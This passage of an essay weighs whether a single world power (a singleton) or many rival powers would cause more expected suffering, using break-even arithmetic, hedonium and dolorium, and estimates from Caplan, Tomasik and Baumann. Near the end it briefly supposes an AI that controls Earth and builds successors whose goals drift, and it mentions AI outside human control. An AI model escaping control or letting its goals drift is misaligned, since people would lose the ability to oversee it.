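In reality, the powers' risks wouldn't be fully independent, since a cruel ideology can spread from one power to another. Suppose half of each power's risk came from a shared cause that would turn all of them cruel. The chance of at least one cruel power would still be about 92%, but there would also be a 2.5% chance that all 100 turned cruel. Dividing the world among them would therefore give less protection against the largest disasters.

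Expected suffering seems the better basis for choosing between the two worlds. A victim suffers just as much whether or not people elsewhere escape, and someone who didn't know where they would be born would face a 5% chance of cruel rule in either world. Still, a person might believe that a civilisation crosses a moral line by allowing cruel rule anywhere, and that further victims add comparatively little to the wrong. That person would have reason to choose the singleton.

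Another rule, maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. Bostrom rejects it, but Sotala and Gloor think it correctly favours actions that avoid the worst suffering. Applied strictly, maximin ranks these two worlds equally, because all 100 powers could turn cruel, however unlikely that is.

### Adding outside checks, war and competition

For a fuller comparison, measure suffering as a percentage of what cruel rule over everyone, for the whole future, would cause. Let p be each power's chance of turning cruel, and h the share of the harm that remains after refuge, foreign intervention and the example of better neighbours have done what they can. Let w be the suffering from wars and threats, and c the suffering from economic competition. Expected suffering in the divided world is then

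p × h + w + c.

If p is 5%, outside checks halve the harm, conflict adds 1% and competition adds 2%, the total is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 5.5%.

We assume for now that a singleton would end all conflict and competition, and that nothing would limit its cruelty if it turned bad. Its expected suffering would then equal its chance of turning cruel, so a world with a singleton would have less expected suffering only if that chance were below 5.5%. The table shows how this break-even point moves when only one number changes.

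| Number changed | Low value | Break-even | High value | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each power's chance of cruelty (5%) | 1% | 3.5% | 20% | 13% |
| Harm left after outside checks (50%) | 10% | 3.5% | 100% | 8% |
| Suffering from conflict (1%) | 0% | 4.5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Suffering from competition (2%) | 0.01% | 3.5% | 20% | 23.5% |

The estimate of suffering from competition affects the break-even point most because its range is so wide. If workers kept miserable for productivity suffer as much as a cruel ruler's victims, the range runs from misery being the most productive state in one job in 10,000 to one job in five. Nobody knows enough about digital minds to rule out either end.

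Outside checks matter less than the debate about tyranny might suggest. Even if they prevented all harm from cruel powers, the break-even point would fall only to 3%, because they would not reduce the harm from war or from practices that every power had adopted.

It is also a mistake to choose the singleton's chance of cruelty separately from p, since much of what makes rulers cruel in one world would do so in the other. Suppose the singleton's chance is k times that of an ordinary power. It then has less expected suffering if

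(k − h) × p < w + c.

If k is 1 and the other numbers are unchanged, the singleton is better whenever p is below 6%. If the contest for sole power favours ruthless people enough to raise k to 2, p must be below 2%, and if k is 5, below about 0.7%. But a constitution that halved the singleton's chance of cruelty would make the singleton better at any value of p, because its internal checks would then help it as much as outside checks help the divided world.

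The model understates the suffering that would continue under a singleton. Firms and provinces would still compete, and a ruler who wasn't cruel might ignore the suffering of digital workers. If half the suffering from conflict and competition continued, the break-even point would fall from 5.5% to about 4%.

The estimate may be far too harsh on singletons in another respect, because it assumes that one that turned cruel would stay cruel for the whole future. If such singletons collapsed or reformed after a tenth of that time on average, and little suffering followed, they would cause a tenth of the harm. The break-even point would then be 55%. No change in the table has nearly as large an effect, so knowing whether a singleton could make itself permanent would be more useful than a better estimate of how often rival powers would fight.

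### Dangers that make one another worse

The model simply adds the dangers together, which may give the wrong answer if risk factors compound, as Baumann guesses.

Suppose that suffering grows with the square of the number of risk factors, so that two factors cause 4 units and four cause 16. A divided world with all four of Baumann's factors (advanced technology, too little effort at prevention, weak law enforcement and bitterly opposed values) would then have 16 units of suffering. A singleton that enforced the law and settled a fair compromise between the factions would remove the last two factors and reduce suffering to 4 units, a cut of three-quarters. If suffering instead grew in direct proportion to the number of factors, removing those two would cut it by only half.

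Compounding can also make a singleton look worse. Suppose each of the four factors has an independent 50% chance of being present. The average number of factors is two, and expected suffering is 5 units. If instead there is a 50% chance of all four and a 50% chance of none, the average is still two, but expected suffering rises to 8 units. Expected suffering therefore depends on how often the factors occur together.

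Rivalry can combine several of Baumann's factors, since an arms race discourages precautions and also makes war more likely. In the main model, if war and competition left the powers completely unable to restrain one another's cruelty, the divided world's total would rise from 5.5% to 8%. A malevolent ruler can also create several dangers at once, by stripping victims of legal protection and silencing people who would have worked on prevention. A singleton under such a ruler might remove one or two of the factors and make the rest much worse.

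### Pleasure and pain made on purpose

So far the model has not included happiness. The argument about manufactured pleasure and pain that Sotala and Gloor report comes from *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012). Shulman calls hardware optimised for pleasure "hedonium" and hardware optimised for pain "dolorium". If a civilisation devoted a substantial share of its resources to either, the feelings of its ordinary inhabitants would be a negligible part of the total pleasure and pain.

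Shulman expects hedonium and dolorium, matter optimized for pleasure and for suffering, to be equally efficient. In animals, the worst pains may be stronger than the best pleasures, because a fatal injury can prevent far more offspring than one mating can produce. Someone designing hardware from scratch could ignore that history and set either feeling to its maximum, so even weak benevolence could lead to more pleasure than suffering.

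Sotala and Gloor point out that an uncompassionate singleton could stop anyone from making hedonium. This counts against a singleton only if pleasure can offset pain. Suppose a divided world produces 2,000 units of pleasure in hedonium and 1,000 units of pain in dolorium, while an indifferent singleton produces no hedonium or dolorium but its workers suffer 10 units of pain. The divided world contains a hundred times as much suffering, even though its net balance is +1,000 units and the singleton's is −10.

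A reader commenting under Shulman's post argued that the two quantities would probably rise together, because rivals could extort factions that valued pleasure for its own sake by threatening to make dolorium. The reader also expected fierce competition to leave little of either, because colonists who used their resources to produce feelings would lose to colonists who used them to reproduce. If so, the risk of dolorium in a divided world would be greatest when competition was mild enough for some powers to pursue what they valued.

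In a reply to Shulman, Knutsson (2017) doubts that the claim of equal efficiency has a clear meaning. Nobody can compare the energy needed to produce a unit of fear and a unit of pride without first defining the units, and he thinks pleasure and pain may be no easier to compare. He also points out that the claim leaves out how hard the hardware is to develop. Dolorium might be easier to invent than hedonium even if the two ran equally efficiently.

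A comparison of expected suffering depends on how much worse dolorium would be than ordinary cruelty, though it doesn't require an exchange rate between pleasure and pain. Suppose dolorium caused 1,000 times as much suffering per unit of energy as ordinary cruelty. An extortionist who carried out a threat with 0.1% of all resources would then cause as much suffering as cruel rule over everyone. A 10% chance of this in the divided world would raise its expected suffering from 5.5% to 15.5% of that amount, and the singleton's break-even point would rise too.

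A sadistic ruler could make dolorium too. If each of the 100 powers were as likely to have such a ruler as the singleton, sadism would add the same expected amount of dolorium to both worlds, before any outside checks. The comparison would therefore depend mainly on how often rivals carried out threats, and on whether a singleton's ruler was more likely to be a sadist than the ruler of one of the 100 powers.

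### Published estimates

Published numbers that compare a singleton directly with a multipolar world are hard to find. The nearest is perhaps Caplan's estimate of a 25% chance of a lasting world totalitarian government if the world unites. If every such government were as cruel as the worst singleton in the model, and the other numbers stayed the same, each separate power would need a 44% chance of turning cruel for the two worlds to have equal expected suffering. But Caplan concedes that such a government might not be very brutal, and it need last only 1,000 years to count in his estimate, which is a very small part of the future considered here.

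Tomasik estimates a 70% chance that settling space would increase suffering, but this estimate doesn't compare worlds with and without a singleton, and it doesn't include how much suffering settlement would cause or prevent. Settlement would still reduce expected suffering if, on average, it prevented more than two and a third times as much in the good cases as it caused in the bad ones. Tomasik's reasons, however, suggest that the bad cases would involve the larger amounts. Life on planets uses a tiny fraction of the energy that stars give off, so settlers could create far more minds than they could rescue.

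A singleton could decide that nobody would leave Earth, while rival powers would find it hard to hold one another to such a decision. If a singleton had a 20% chance of keeping everyone on Earth, and suffering there were negligible by comparison, its expected suffering would fall by a fifth, and the break-even point would rise from 5.5% to about 6.9%. Even 20% may be too hopeful, since Tomasik expects the people who keep developing advanced technology to end up with most of the world's power, and those people will tend to want to expand.

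If humans stay on Earth, aliens might also settle space in their place. Tomasik supposes that compassionate humans would cause half as much suffering in space as aliens would. If humans were sure to keep control, settling space would reduce expected suffering when the chance of alien settlers was above 50%. If there were a 50% chance that uncompassionate forces would take over Earth's settlements and behave as badly as the aliens, the threshold would rise to 75%. A singleton that kept humane values stable would lower the threshold back toward 50%. Tomasik thinks that carrying out human values in the long run seems to require such a singleton, but its designers would have to care about those values.

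In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik also gives what he calls "made-up" amounts of suffering for two kinds of AI. The total for a typical AI outside human control is 210 units, including 20 for suffering subroutines and 80 for experiments and simulations. Most of the rest is for possibilities that nobody can yet foresee. The total for an AI that follows human wishes is about 228 units, after he subtracts 50 for unforeseen ways of reducing suffering. The difference of 18 units is too small to support a conclusion when the guesses are this rough.

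The individual entries are more useful than the totals. Sadists account for only 15 of the roughly 278 units that the human-inspired AI causes before the subtraction. Simulations that people value for their own sake account for 100, because a few of them might contain horrific experiences. If these estimates are even roughly right, a comparison based mostly on cruel rulers misses the larger danger, and a singleton would need good rules about science, industry and entertainment as well as a kind ruler. But neither total has an entry for wars or threats between rival powers, so the figures can't show how much suffering a singleton would prevent by ending them.

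### When the singleton forms

Baumann points out that the multipolar world would shape any later singleton, so it also matters when one forms. The world is multipolar now, so choosing a singleton also means choosing how long to wait for it.

Delaying a singleton can add very little expected suffering. Suppose the future lasts a million years, suffering is spread evenly over it, and a singleton would have a 4% chance of turning cruel, compared with 5.5% for a divided world. Delaying the singleton by 1,000 years would add 0.0015 percentage points to expected suffering. If people used that time to lower its chance of turning cruel from 4% to 3.99%, that would more than offset the increase. Baumann similarly thinks that s-risks depend on the steady state after technology has matured, whereas the order in which inventions arrive matters more for risks such as extinction.

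But the years of waiting might make the singleton worse. If each century of hostile rivalry added half a percentage point to its 4% chance of turning cruel, that chance would pass the break-even point after three centuries. Some groups might also settle distant stars beyond its reach in the meantime. If Baumann is right that dangers compound, a singleton could prevent the most suffering in a world where rivalry had become vicious, but the powers that won such a rivalry would be poor candidates to found one.

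An early singleton must also be compared with the possibility of a better one later. Suppose a world that stays divided for now has a 40% chance of forming a singleton after careful negotiation, with a 3% risk of cruelty, and a 60% chance of remaining divided, with a 5.5% risk. Ignoring the short wait, the overall risk is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 5.5% = 4.5%, so an early singleton would reduce expected suffering only if its own risk were below 4.5%. Tomasik cautions that this kind of argument relies on future people to use their options well, and he expects them to get it wrong much of the time.

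According to Tomasik, one advantage of a fast transition to superintelligence is a greater chance of a singleton, which could avert disastrous conflict among AIs, while one advantage of a slow transition is that many parties have more time to take part and reach compromises. A singleton that ended rivalry sooner would therefore probably have goals that fewer people had helped to choose.

Rivalry could return even after a singleton formed. Tomasik reports Oesterheld's suggestion that an AI in control of Earth might hurry to build more powerful successors in case it had to compete with alien civilisations. If it couldn't check that they fully shared its goals, those goals would drift, and a singleton that began with humane values might lose them.
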